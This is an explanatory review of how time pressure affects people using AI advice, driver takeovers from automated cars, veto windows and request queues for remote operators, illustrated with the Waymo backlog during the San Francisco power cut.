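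Advice can still help people most when they are in a hurry, because they do so badly without it. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to play doctors treating sick aliens. For each patient, participants applied a set of rules to a list of symptoms to choose a medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, an inferior but workable one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. These answers scored 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively, so the AI averaged 0.70.

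In the second of their two experiments, 316 people each worked one 20-minute shift. Some saw no timers, while others saw one counting down the shift and another counting down a recommended 60 seconds per patient. The table gives the average results. Overreliance here is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that a participant followed.

| Advice | Timers | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
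|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Before the person answers | No | 0.77 | 76 | 0.41 |
| Before the person answers | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 0.59 |
| After a first answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 0.36 |
| After a first answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 0.44 |

The timers lowered scores by 0.15 points per puzzle for people without advice, but by only 0.03 for people with it. With the timers on, getting advice before answering saved only 3 seconds compared with no advice, so its main benefit was accuracy.

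In the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, advice brought no overall gain. The researchers asked 479 people to predict whether students would pass a course, and the participants had three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked. People without advice were right in 61.9% of cases, the AI in 60%, and the advised groups in 61.0% to 61.9%. Where the AI was both unsure and wrong, people without advice were right 61.8% of the time and advised people only 36% to 44%. Advised people avoided some of their own mistakes but adopted some of the AI's. Both experiments' results would make sense if advice helps mainly when the AI is clearly better than the person would be in the same time. The alien AI was much better than a hurried participant, but the student AI was only about as good as a participant without advice.

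*Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) describes a study in which people had to recognise objects in road traffic within a fixed time. In the AI-first arrangement, the AI marked objects and the person checked them. In the human-first arrangement, the person judged first and, if the AI disagreed, the system prompted them to reconsider. The table gives the error rates.

| Time limit | Person alone | AI first | Human first |
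|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.20 | – | – |
| 6 s | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 8 s | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 10 s | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

At 6 and 8 seconds, people did better without the AI. At 10 seconds, people checking the AI's marks (AI-first) did better, but only because the error rate of people working alone had more than doubled. Söffker and Shyshova conclude that too much time makes people less reliable. That would reverse the usual speed-accuracy trade-off, and the AI-first group showed no similar rise in errors. The cause may instead be a difference in the participants or images. The paper gives no margins of error that would help to decide between these explanations.

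A summary table in the paper appears to swap the labels on two overall error rates, listing 19.8% for human-first and 30.1% for AI-first. In the paper's other two tables, AI-first has the lower error rate, at about 20%.

The paper also lists an error rate of 0.11 for the AI alone, lower than any human result. This figure is 1 minus the AI's mean average precision, a score that combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. It isn't the share of decisions the AI gets wrong, so it can't be meaningfully compared with a human error rate. In the human-first trials, 17% of all decisions ended in a wrong answer after a correction by the AI, which is more than 11%.

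To find out whether advice helps, a designer needs to test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, on the same cases and under the same time limit.

### Before or after the person's own judgement

In the alien experiment, the timers raised overreliance from 0.41 to 0.59 when the advice came before the person's answer, and only from 0.36 to 0.44 when it came afterwards. But under the timers, people were 14 seconds faster when the advice came first, and the scores for the two orders were too close to tell apart.

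The better choice depends on whether other cases are waiting. At those average speeds, a person could finish 29 puzzles in a 20-minute shift with advice before the answer, and about 22 with advice afterwards. The faster method would earn more points in total, so it would suit someone with a queue of patients. A person who has one serious decision to make and a minute to spare gains nothing from saving 14 seconds, and may prefer the method that makes wrong advice easier to resist.

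The evidence for the rise in overreliance is weaker than the table suggests. In their first experiment, with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off between five-minute shifts. Overreliance on advice shown before people answered rose only from 0.51 to 0.56, which was not statistically significant. People who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers disappeared, so the shifts without timers were no longer a fair comparison. The second experiment avoided this problem by assigning each person to only one condition. In both experiments, participants could exceed the 60-second limit for each patient without losing the puzzle, so the limit made people feel rushed more than it set a real deadline.

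Experiments with shorter time limits support the same conclusion. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of them. Rieger and Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. The shorter limit reduced performance with and without automated advice, and participants accepted many wrong recommendations. Tatasciore and Loft gave people 12 or 25 seconds to choose an unmanned vehicle for a mission, and people caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds.

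### Why hurried people keep the first answer they see

A likely explanation is *anchoring*, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it until it seems plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so people who are short of time stop sooner. Rastogi and colleagues represent this with a modified form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

odds of an answer = (evidence)^α × (advice)^β × (prior odds)^γ

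Each term in brackets is a ratio measuring how strongly that source favours the answer. A rational person sets all three exponents to 1, while an anchored person gives the advice an exponent, β, above 1. Suppose a student's record favours failing by 3 to 1, the AI's advice favours passing by 2 to 1, and the prior odds are even. A rational person predicts failure, at odds of 3 to 2. If β is 2, the advice counts as 4 to 1, and the person predicts a pass.

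Rastogi and colleagues tested whether more time makes people less anchored to an AI's prediction. They trained 47 people to predict students' results and told them that the AI was 85% accurate. Participants then saw 36 cases with the AI's prediction, including eight in which the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected about 10% of the other predictions at every time limit, so extra time helped them spot the errors without making them reject advice in general.

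The size of the effect is uncertain, because the margin of error runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second. The experiment also can't show whether β fell, because participants with 25 seconds could read more of the student's record. That would strengthen the evidence term and affect their answers in the same way as a lower β.

### Dividing the time around the advice

When advice comes after a first answer, people need time both to form that answer and to reconsider it. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied these two periods separately. The effect of shortening the first period depended on the task. Shortening the second usually made people rely on the AI less. Overall, participants tended to keep their first answers.

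Time pressure can increase or reduce reliance on AI advice, depending on when the advice appears. People in a hurry tend to keep the AI's answer if they see it before forming their own, and to keep their own if they have already formed one. Suppose a person has 20 seconds to decide, and needs 12 to form an answer and 10 to weigh the advice. If the advice comes after the answer, only 8 seconds are left to weigh it, and the person will probably ignore it even when it is right.

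People in the road-object study had the opposite problem. In the human-first trials, the AI's corrections led to 574 wrong final answers and only 169 right ones. This may be because people took a prompt to reconsider as a sign that their first answer was wrong and had too little time to check.

Another risk of giving advice after a person's first answer is that the AI may repeat their mistake. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, call this false confirmation. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each round came with a timer. The experts were more likely to follow the AI when its estimate was close to their own earlier, mistaken one.

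The timer made the experts rely more on the AI but weakened the link between that reliance and their earlier mistakes, which Rosbach and colleagues had not expected. Hurried experts may have consulted their own judgement less, which would make the AI's agreement with it matter less. The experts were doing a routine part of their job, so greater reliance under time pressure isn't limited to novices solving puzzles.

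People should be more reassured by an AI's agreement when they and the AI tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a person and an AI are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong about 6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the AI's agreement adds no information, and the answer is still wrong 20% of the time.

### Showing advice only when it is needed

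A system can save reading time by showing advice only in some cases. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this by asking people whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right in 92.5% of cases. In one experiment, the advice appeared only when it contradicted the person's first answer. Participants followed it less often than advice they saw together with the photographs, and they were more confident when rejecting wrong advice. In another experiment, participants could choose whether to see the advice, and they followed it more when they had asked for it.

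None of these arrangements significantly changed overall performance, because people who resist wrong advice also tend to resist correct advice. With an AI this accurate, even a small loss of trust can cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose the AI is right in 925 of 1,000 cases, and a new design makes people reject 20 percentage points more of the wrong advice and 2 points more of the correct advice. They would avoid 15 errors and make 18.5 new ones. These experiments tested when people should receive advice, not how long they had to decide, so they don't show whether selective advice would help someone who has 5 seconds.

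A system could also adapt to the person. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who overrelied more and those who overrelied less. On hard puzzles under the timers, those who overrelied more were right 55% of the time with advice before the answer and 70% with advice afterwards. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with advice before the answer. Behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted behaviour in the next ten, so a system could identify which kind of person it was advising.

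This analysis was exploratory, and it needs cases with known correct answers, which a hospital may not have until much later. Changing the form of advice unpredictably may also do harm. In the first alien experiment, people under timers who received a random mixture of no advice, advice before and advice after scored 0.65, while those who always received advice before scored 0.72 and those who always received it after scored 0.75. The second experiment found no significant difference.

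### Telling people what to do

The wording of a message determines how much work it leaves to the person. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) compared two ways of alerting a pilot to an engine failure during takeoff. A conventional display gave the caution "Engine Failure", and the pilot had to work out whether stopping was still safe. The alternative showed "Go" or "Abort". Pilots made better decisions with the more direct message.

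A direct message such as "Abort" saves time because the machine has already compared the aircraft's speed with V1, the takeoff decision speed. But it doesn't identify the fault, so the pilot can't tell from it what to check. If the message is "Engine Failure", the pilot can check it against the engine instruments.

Direct instructions can also go out of date, a property that Inagaki and colleagues call time-fragility. Suppose V1 is 75 m/s and the aircraft is gaining 2 m/s every second. An "Abort" message that appears at 73 m/s is correct for one second. A pilot who takes two seconds to respond will start braking at 77 m/s, too fast to stop safely. A system that allows for this pilot's response time would stop showing "Abort" at 71 m/s.

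Inagaki and colleagues proposed a display that shows pilots how long a message will stay valid. They argued that a message's time-fragility may affect both pilots' trust in the automation and their self-confidence. A pilot who sees "Abort" change to "Go" might think the computer had made a mistake, even though each message was correct when it appeared.

### Displaying only what is worth reading

An accurate and relevant item can still be a bad use of the screen if it won't change the decision. Eric Horvitz and Matthew Barry proposed a rule for this problem in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (1995), which grew out of work on displays for NASA's Mission Control Center. In simplified form, it is:

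value of displaying an item = (expected value of the person's action after reading it) − (expected value of the person's action without it) − (cost of the reading time)

The program calculates both expected values from its own probabilities, but it also has to predict what the person would do. Suppose the pressure in an engine appears to fall, and the program infers from several sensors that there is probably a leak. It estimates an expected value of 86 units for shutting the engine down and 36 for leaving it running. The controller suspects a faulty sensor and is about to leave the engine running. Displaying a second sensor reading has a 60% probability of changing the controller's mind, so it would add an expected 0.6 × (86 − 36) = 30 units. If the controller takes 4 seconds to read it and each second of delay reduces the value by 3 units, displaying the reading has a net value of 18 units.

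If the controller was already going to shut the engine down, showing the same reading would gain nothing and lose 12 units, so the program should leave it off the screen, however strong the evidence it provides. This rule resembles the comparison for deciding when a program should stop computing, except that the time used is the person's.

A weakness of the rule is that the program uses its own model to evaluate the evidence. If that model wrongly gives a leak a high probability, the program may assign no value to the one reading that would expose the error. The model may also be wrong about what the controller already knows. Controllers therefore need a quick way to call up anything the program has left out.

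Showing people how confident the AI is may help them decide where to spend their time. In their second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave one group 25 seconds for cases where the AI was unsure and 10 seconds for the rest. The group's overall accuracy was 61.0%, no better than the 61.5% of a group that always had about 18 seconds. Another group had the same uneven times but also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. When the AI was unsure and wrong, this group was right in 43.8% of cases, compared with 37.5% for the group that got the extra time but no label.

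The label may therefore have helped people use the extra time, though it didn't significantly raise overall accuracy. No group saw the label with equal times for every case, so we can't tell whether it would have worked without the extra seconds. Unexpectedly, when the AI was confident, people with 10 seconds and no label agreed with it in 84% of cases, compared with about 88% in the groups with other time rules. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that these participants distrusted the AI.

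### How much to explain

An explanation saves time if the person can check it faster than they can solve the problem alone. Let s be the time to solve the problem, c the time to check the advice and p the probability that the advice is right. If checking always exposes wrong advice, and the person then solves the problem from the start, the average time is

c + (1 − p) × s

Checking the AI's advice saves time on average if the check takes less time than deciding without advice, multiplied by the chance that the AI is right. In the alien experiment, hurried people without advice took 44 seconds, and the AI chose the best medicine 60% of the time, so a check would have to take less than about 26 seconds.

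The average time can be misleading when there is a hard deadline. If the check takes 20 seconds, the average time is 38 seconds, but a person who finds that the advice is wrong needs 64 and will always miss a 60-second deadline. A person who copies the wrong advice without checking it meets the deadline but gives the wrong answer. To make the check useful, the designer has to shorten it to less than 16 seconds or provide a safe action for people who reject the advice and have no time to find another answer.

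The explanations in the alien task were short and easy to verify. The AI named one intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, that led to the medicine, and the participant could look it up in the rules. Swaroop and colleagues caution that other kinds of explanation may have different effects.

Explanations of AI advice often fail to help even without a time limit. Kokje and colleagues cite studies where explanations improved performance, others where they made no difference, and others where they increased overreliance. In their own experiments, showing people a similarity score for two faces helped no more than showing them only "match" or "mismatch". A longer explanation can make advice more persuasive without making it easier to check. Someone with seconds to decide is therefore better served by one fact they can verify, with the full reasoning left for the review afterwards.

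### Responsibility for advised decisions

Advice can change how people feel about a decision without visibly changing the decision. Salatino and colleagues asked 36 military cadets and officers in Brussels to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack. In some scenarios the right choice was clear. In others, an attack would remove enemy forces but risk harming civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds, and in half the conditions they saw an AI's recommendation after reading the scenario.

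Participants attacked in 96% of the cases that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly did not, and 60% of the morally difficult ones. The researchers report no effect of the time limit or the AI on these rates. Participants also rated their responsibility from −100 to 100. The average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. By time limit, it was 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with 4 seconds.

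Salatino and colleagues interpret the lower responsibility rating at 4 seconds as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. The experiment provides little evidence for this, because the attack rate doesn't show whether people followed wrong recommendations. Two groups could attack equally often, one by judging each case and the other by copying the AI. The drop in the rating is also small, about 2 points on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible. The ratings do suggest that people who make the final decision with AI advice may feel less responsible than when they decide alone.

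### From laboratory puzzles to ambulances

Emergency medical crews work under real deadlines, and their work differs from solving a puzzle on a screen. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 emergency medical clinicians in the United States. The clinicians used AI mostly for training and paperwork, and rarely while treating a patient. Nineteen worried about its accuracy, and 15 worried that it would distract them or add to their workload. Four thought it might take too long, especially if they had to check its answers against another source. The interviews collected opinions and did not test AI advice, but they describe working conditions that the experiments left out.

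The alien AI had every relevant fact from the start, but ambulance crews often start with wrong information. Nineteen of the clinicians described information becoming distorted as it passed from the caller to the dispatcher to the crew. One had arrived at calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. An AI that relied on the dispatcher's notes would repeat such errors, and a crew that read its advice on the way might anchor on the wrong illness.

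Someone also has to give the AI the facts. Under the timers, the alien doctors were 3 seconds faster when they got advice before answering than when they got none, but typing in a patient's age, symptoms and blood pressure would take longer than that. Nearly all the equipment that Hou and colleagues list already needs the clinician's eyes and hands, so a system that collects readings directly from the monitors would take less of the crew's attention than one that asks questions.

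Unlike in the puzzles, time in an ambulance call is less scarce at some points than at others. One paramedic described looking up treatment protocols on the way to a patient. Advice about a rare condition could arrive during that drive, when the crew has minutes to read it, and a short reminder could follow once they reach the patient. One crew member often assesses and treats the patient while the other talks to the family and collects information, so the second could read the advice and pass on only what matters.

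Training changes which advice is useful. Nine clinicians said that under stress they fall back on what they have practised. Hou and colleagues cite a simulation in which paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication, recall of the case and overall performance got worse. Reminding an experienced crew of a familiar step would therefore add little. The clinicians' suggestions included help with rarely used protocols, such as those for children's medication, help with dose calculations, and automatic records of treatment times.

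People accept more wrong advice when they have less time to check it. This finding is the most likely to carry over to ambulance crews, because it appeared in studies of puzzles, luggage X-rays and unmanned vehicles. It is less clear how crews would use extra time after the advice appears. Hou and colleagues cite research in which people with enough time followed AI less blindly, whereas Cao and colleagues found that people with longer to make the final decision followed it more. Both can be true if extra time helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice. A trial in ambulances would have to count good advice accepted and bad advice rejected separately, because a crew that checks the advice and a crew that obeys it unchecked could agree with it equally often.

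## Handing control to a person in time

When a machine reaches the limit of what it can do, it may have to hand a decision back to a person who has only been watching. An automated car does this with a takeover request. A driver who receives one usually needs longer to respond than one who has been driving all along.

Unlike a driver who has been steering, one who has been reading does not know how fast the car is going or which lanes are free, and does not have both hands on the wheel. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides the takeover into stages: the driver perceives the request, works out what is happening, chooses a response, moves hands and feet back to the controls, and only then steers or brakes.

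The person also has to find out what the machine has done. Suppose an automatic system turns an aircraft off its route to keep it clear of another, then hands over to an air traffic controller. The controller has to learn the reason for the turn before they can safely reverse it. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, point out that taking over can therefore take longer than handling the same situation without automation. The person may also be slower at the task than before it was automated, because skills fade without practice.

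### How long drivers take to respond

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated cars, with 4,556 participants. They measured *takeover time*, which runs from the request (or the event that should prompt the driver) to the first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

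Many of the studies compared two conditions while holding everything else the same. The table gives the average differences.

| Comparison | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time to respond, compared with less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else | +1.19 s |
| Traffic, compared with an empty road | +0.49 s |
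| Looking at something else with hands free, compared with no other task | +0.29 s |
| A request the driver could anticipate, compared with a surprise | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The rows on closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal rest on five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect.

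The second takeover was one second faster than the first, which matters when applying these results to real cars. Participants in an experiment know that something will happen soon, and many take over several times in an hour. A car owner might get a first request after months of uneventful driving. Almost all the studies also used simulators, and only five used a real car.

Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stress that individual drivers can take much longer than average to respond, and that collisions happen among these outliers. The log-normal formula can be used to estimate roughly how many there are. In the studies that reported both figures, the mean takeover time was about 1.12 times the median, which corresponds to a log-spread of 0.48. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, 7% of drivers would not have touched the controls after 5 seconds, and about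 1 in 600 would not have after 10. Among drivers holding a device, whose mean was 3.61 seconds, the figures rise to 18% and about 1 in 110. The 10-second figures depend on the curve's far tail, where there is little data, so they could easily be several times too high or too low.

A newer meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, also found that alerts shorten takeover time, but by 65%, far more than the 0.58 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found. It also associated head-up displays, which project information onto the windscreen, with takeovers about 15% faster.

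The two meta-analyses disagree about traffic. In the newer one, takeover time fell as traffic increased. Both results are plausible because other cars make the choice harder but also make the situation feel more urgent. A designer who measures response time on an empty road therefore can't assume that it will be longer, or shorter, in traffic.

### Touching the controls and controlling the car

A driver can grab the wheel in a second without knowing which lane is free. Takeover time measures how long the driver takes to make the first movement, but controlling the car well takes longer. Researchers judge the quality of control by measures such as how hard the driver brakes afterward, how well the car keeps its lane and whether it crashes.

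A longer time budget can reduce the speed of a takeover while improving its quality. Zhang and colleagues cite a review by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers with 3 seconds to respond took 1.14 seconds on average, while drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04. This does not mean that drivers need only 1.14 seconds, because another review they cite found that longer budgets went with slower but better takeovers. That review concluded that less than 7 seconds is too little for a fully distracted driver, and a third review concluded that 10 seconds is adequate.

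Some of the extra time is presumably useful, as when a driver checks a mirror, and some of it is spent because the driver isn't in a hurry. The drivers with the 60-second countdown waited almost 20 seconds on average, which is a poor measure of how fast they could have taken over. Takeover time can therefore be longer than drivers need when they have plenty of time, and shorter than they need when they have very little.

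Some factors have a clearer effect on how well a person drives after taking over than on how quickly they take over. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review, lists four factors that significantly change takeover time: the time budget, repeated takeovers, handheld tasks and silent failures, in which the automation stops working without an alert. Its list of factors that affect the driving afterwards is longer and adds trust, fatigue and alcohol, among others. A tired driver could therefore pass a reaction-time test but steer badly after taking over.

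Statistical models can predict some outcomes of a takeover. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) used 753 simulated takeovers to build models and another 729 to check them. The models predicted takeover time and the probability of a crash accurately, but braking only moderately well. The time budget, traffic density and the number of previous takeovers had strong effects. However, every takeover used to build the models involved two crashed vehicles blocking the lane, so the models may be less accurate when the driver first has to work out what the problem is.

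### Quick reactions that ignored the cues

Clearer guidance could help a driver choose an action faster, but only if the driver takes it in. In *Participants’ Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Behavior in High-Stress Situations in Simulator Studies*, Usai, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) had 24 people play Tetris while a simulated car drove itself. In one scenario, a broken-down vehicle stood in the middle lane of a motorway. The left lane was full of traffic and the right lane was free, so the driver could stop or move right.

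Eight of the drivers had a display that showed a red "wall" along the left lane and a green arrow pointing right. Three of them still steered left and hit the traffic. Two of the three had chosen to change lanes at once, while the third had looked around first.

The display may still have helped. In a group with the same automation but no such cues, four of seven drivers steered left. Across the experiment's two scenarios, that group failed in 7 of 14 takeovers, while drivers with the cues failed in 5 of 16. The numbers are too small to establish a difference, and Usai and colleagues call their observations qualitative.

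They suggest that the three drivers traded accuracy for speed, but also that the drivers may not have noticed or understood the cues. The cues disappeared as soon as the driver took over, so a driver who reacted immediately had the least time to see them, which is another possible reason. Leaving the red wall in place for a few more seconds would be an easy way to test this.

In a second study, Usai and colleagues asked eight people to collect objects in a virtual warehouse as quickly as they could. When they left a marked path, the view pulsed red and an alarm sounded. Participants averaged 18.6 seconds off the path with the warnings and 19.9 seconds without them, but the difference was not significant. Nobody had told them what the warnings meant. Three worked it out and stayed on the path, and one understood the sound but ignored it to save time. A warning that needs interpreting is a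 poor choice for a takeover, when the driver may have only a few seconds.

### Ten seconds in the UN rules

UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's speed and steering while the driver does something else. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes (GlobalAutoRegs, 2021).

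When the system reaches its limits, it must prompt the driver to take over, and it must keep driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the prompt before it begins to stop by itself, unless there is a severe failure. The driver can override the system at any time.

Ten seconds is almost four times the average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found, and it matches the time judged adequate in one of the earlier reviews. It should be enough for most drivers to take over, but there is less evidence that it is enough for them to drive well, particularly if they have been asleep or face a complicated junction.

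The regulation also requires the car to switch off films and other activities on its built-in screens as soon as it requests a takeover. In the meta-analysis, looking at a screen with hands free added only 0.29 seconds, while holding a device added 1.33 seconds. Switching off the screens addresses the smaller delay, but the car cannot make a driver put down a phone.

A 10-second handover works only if the car can detect the problem at least 10 seconds before reaching it. At 130 km/h a car covers 361 m in that time. If its sensors detect a stationary obstacle at 200 m, it will reach the obstacle in 5.5 seconds, so the automation has to brake or swerve by itself. A takeover request is suitable for the end of a motorway or roadworks on the map, because the system can identify these in advance.

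On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as number 185 and reports that the final changes included amendments to the fallback requirements, which govern what happens when the system cannot continue. Manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. A parallel global regulation, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also requires virtual, track and road tests, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service.

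Regulation 157 came into force seven months after it was adopted, and on the same schedule the new regulation would apply from early 2027. The new rules do not eliminate handovers. A car without a driver has nobody on board to take over, but its operator may still rely on people in a remote office to respond to requests from the car.

### A veto is a handover in reverse

With a takeover request, the person must act to take over the decision, while a level 6 system keeps control of it unless the person vetoes the action.

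The difference between a takeover request and a veto window matters most when the person does nothing. If a driver ignores a takeover request, the car stops, but an operator who misses a veto window has in effect agreed to the action. A record with few vetoes may therefore mean that the machine made few mistakes or that the operator wasn't watching.

A veto gives a person a real chance to object only if they receive an alert, can understand the proposed action in time, can stop it, and are not busy with another request. Suppose the alert reaches an operator in 95% of cases, the operator recognises a bad action in time in 80%, the stop control works in 95%, and the operator is free in 70%. If these figures are independent, the operator will stop only 51% of the machine's mistakes, even though no single figure is below 70%.

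An alert needs a sound or a vibration because the operator may be looking elsewhere. The operator's understanding then depends on the question the machine presents. Nylin and colleagues illustrate this with two aircraft whose paths cross. The automation's best solution is to turn one aircraft to the right, but that would bring it too close to airspace that another controller manages. The automation has no authority to arrange an exception, but it can present its own controller, who routinely handles such plans and agreements, with the single question of whether one can be arranged. The controller does not have to take over the traffic or reconstruct the whole conflict.

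The automation must also ask early enough for the controller to answer while the aircraft can still make the turn. If the controller doesn't answer in time, the automation can still turn the aircraft left, but the flight will be longer. Nylin and colleagues propose that the automation monitor the controller's workload and use it to decide when to ask. They developed the idea with a scripted simulation of future air traffic control, which doesn't show whether controllers would respond faster.

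To stop the action, an operator needs a button within reach and permission to press it, and the system has to enter a safe state afterwards. An operator who expects to get in trouble for unnecessary stops will hesitate, which uses up the time available to act.

The last condition is easy to overlook because designers usually test one request at a time. Suppose the time an operator needs to judge a proposed action is lognormally distributed, with a median of 6 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, and the veto window lasts 10 seconds. The operator will be too late in 15% of cases. If the operator spends the first 5 seconds finishing another request, that rises to 64%.

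### When requests have to wait

An operator who serves many machines is often busy, and the time a request spends waiting can be much longer than the time it takes to answer. Suppose one operator needs 30 seconds per request on average. Requests arrive at random, the answering times also vary at random (some take a few seconds, a few take minutes), and the operator handles requests in order. If λ requests arrive per minute and the operator can answer μ per minute, the standard queueing formula is

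mean wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

Here μ is 2. The table shows what happens as requests become more frequent. The waits do not include the 30 seconds for the answer.

| Requests per minute | Operator busy | Mean wait | Still waiting after 10 s | Still waiting after 2 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 10 s | 19% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 30 s | 42% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 1.5 min | 69% | 28% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 4.5 min | 87% | 60% |
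| 1.9 | 95% | 9.5 min | 93% | 78% |

Going from 1 request a minute to 1.8 increases the work by 80% but makes the mean wait nine times as long, because a busy operator has few idle moments to catch up after several requests arrive together. Even 1 request a minute is too many for a system with a 10-second veto window, since 42% of the windows would close before the operator had looked at the request.

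If requests arrive at 2 a minute or more, the backlog grows without limit. If 3 arrive each minute for an hour, the operator answers 120 of the 180, and the last one in the queue waits about half an hour. Even if requests then drop to 1 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another hour.

When requests arrive at 1.8 a minute, halving their number cuts the mean wait from 4.5 minutes to 25 seconds. Adding a second operator who shares the same queue instead cuts it to about 8 seconds. The second operator has to be at work when the surge begins, because a long queue will form before someone called in from home can arrive.

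The formula assumes that requests arrive independently. That is reasonable when one car meets a badly parked lorry and another meets a confusing junction, but the assumption fails when a single event causes every car to send the same request.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before it goes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and delayed responses. Some cars stood still while they waited, which added to the congestion.

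Waymo (2026) later gave the California Public Utilities Commission a timeline. The company detected some dark traffic lights as early as noon, but its cars had no notable difficulties for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose markedly above their usual volume, and responses slowed. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm. This abrupt change after hours of normal operation fits the pattern in the table for a team nearing its capacity, but Waymo did not publish the request rates needed to confirm that explanation.

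Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and counted under the Commission's rules as needing outside help. Over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that not all of these stops happened at dark traffic lights and some came from ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, and one car could stop several times.

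City records show that the delays affected other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Possible explanations are a backlog that took time to clear and cars that were still leaving the streets.

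City dispatchers trying to get the blocked streets cleared also had to wait on Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. They called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to a summary of a later public hearing by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo blamed the same surge in requests for the slow answers.

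Waymo and the city disagree on how often emergency workers had to move the cars themselves. Waymo knew of two cases, while the city counted at least four and believed that its busy staff had left others unrecorded. Both had an interest in the answer because the Commission was considering new rules for driverless taxis. But they agree that Waymo's staff could not give the cars answers quickly enough.

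Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. If each answer took 30 seconds, as in the example, 70 assistants could handle 140 requests a minute. If all 829 cars had been in the affected area at once and each had asked for help every six minutes, they would have left almost none of that capacity for Waymo's other cities. A large team copes better with random variation than a single operator does, but that advantage disappears when the whole fleet needs help at once.

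The real intervention rates are not public. All seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. They were more willing to discuss network delays. Waymo's messages take 150 milliseconds to reach assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds to reach those abroad. Such delays matter for steering a car remotely, but they were a tiny part of a wait that lasted minutes.

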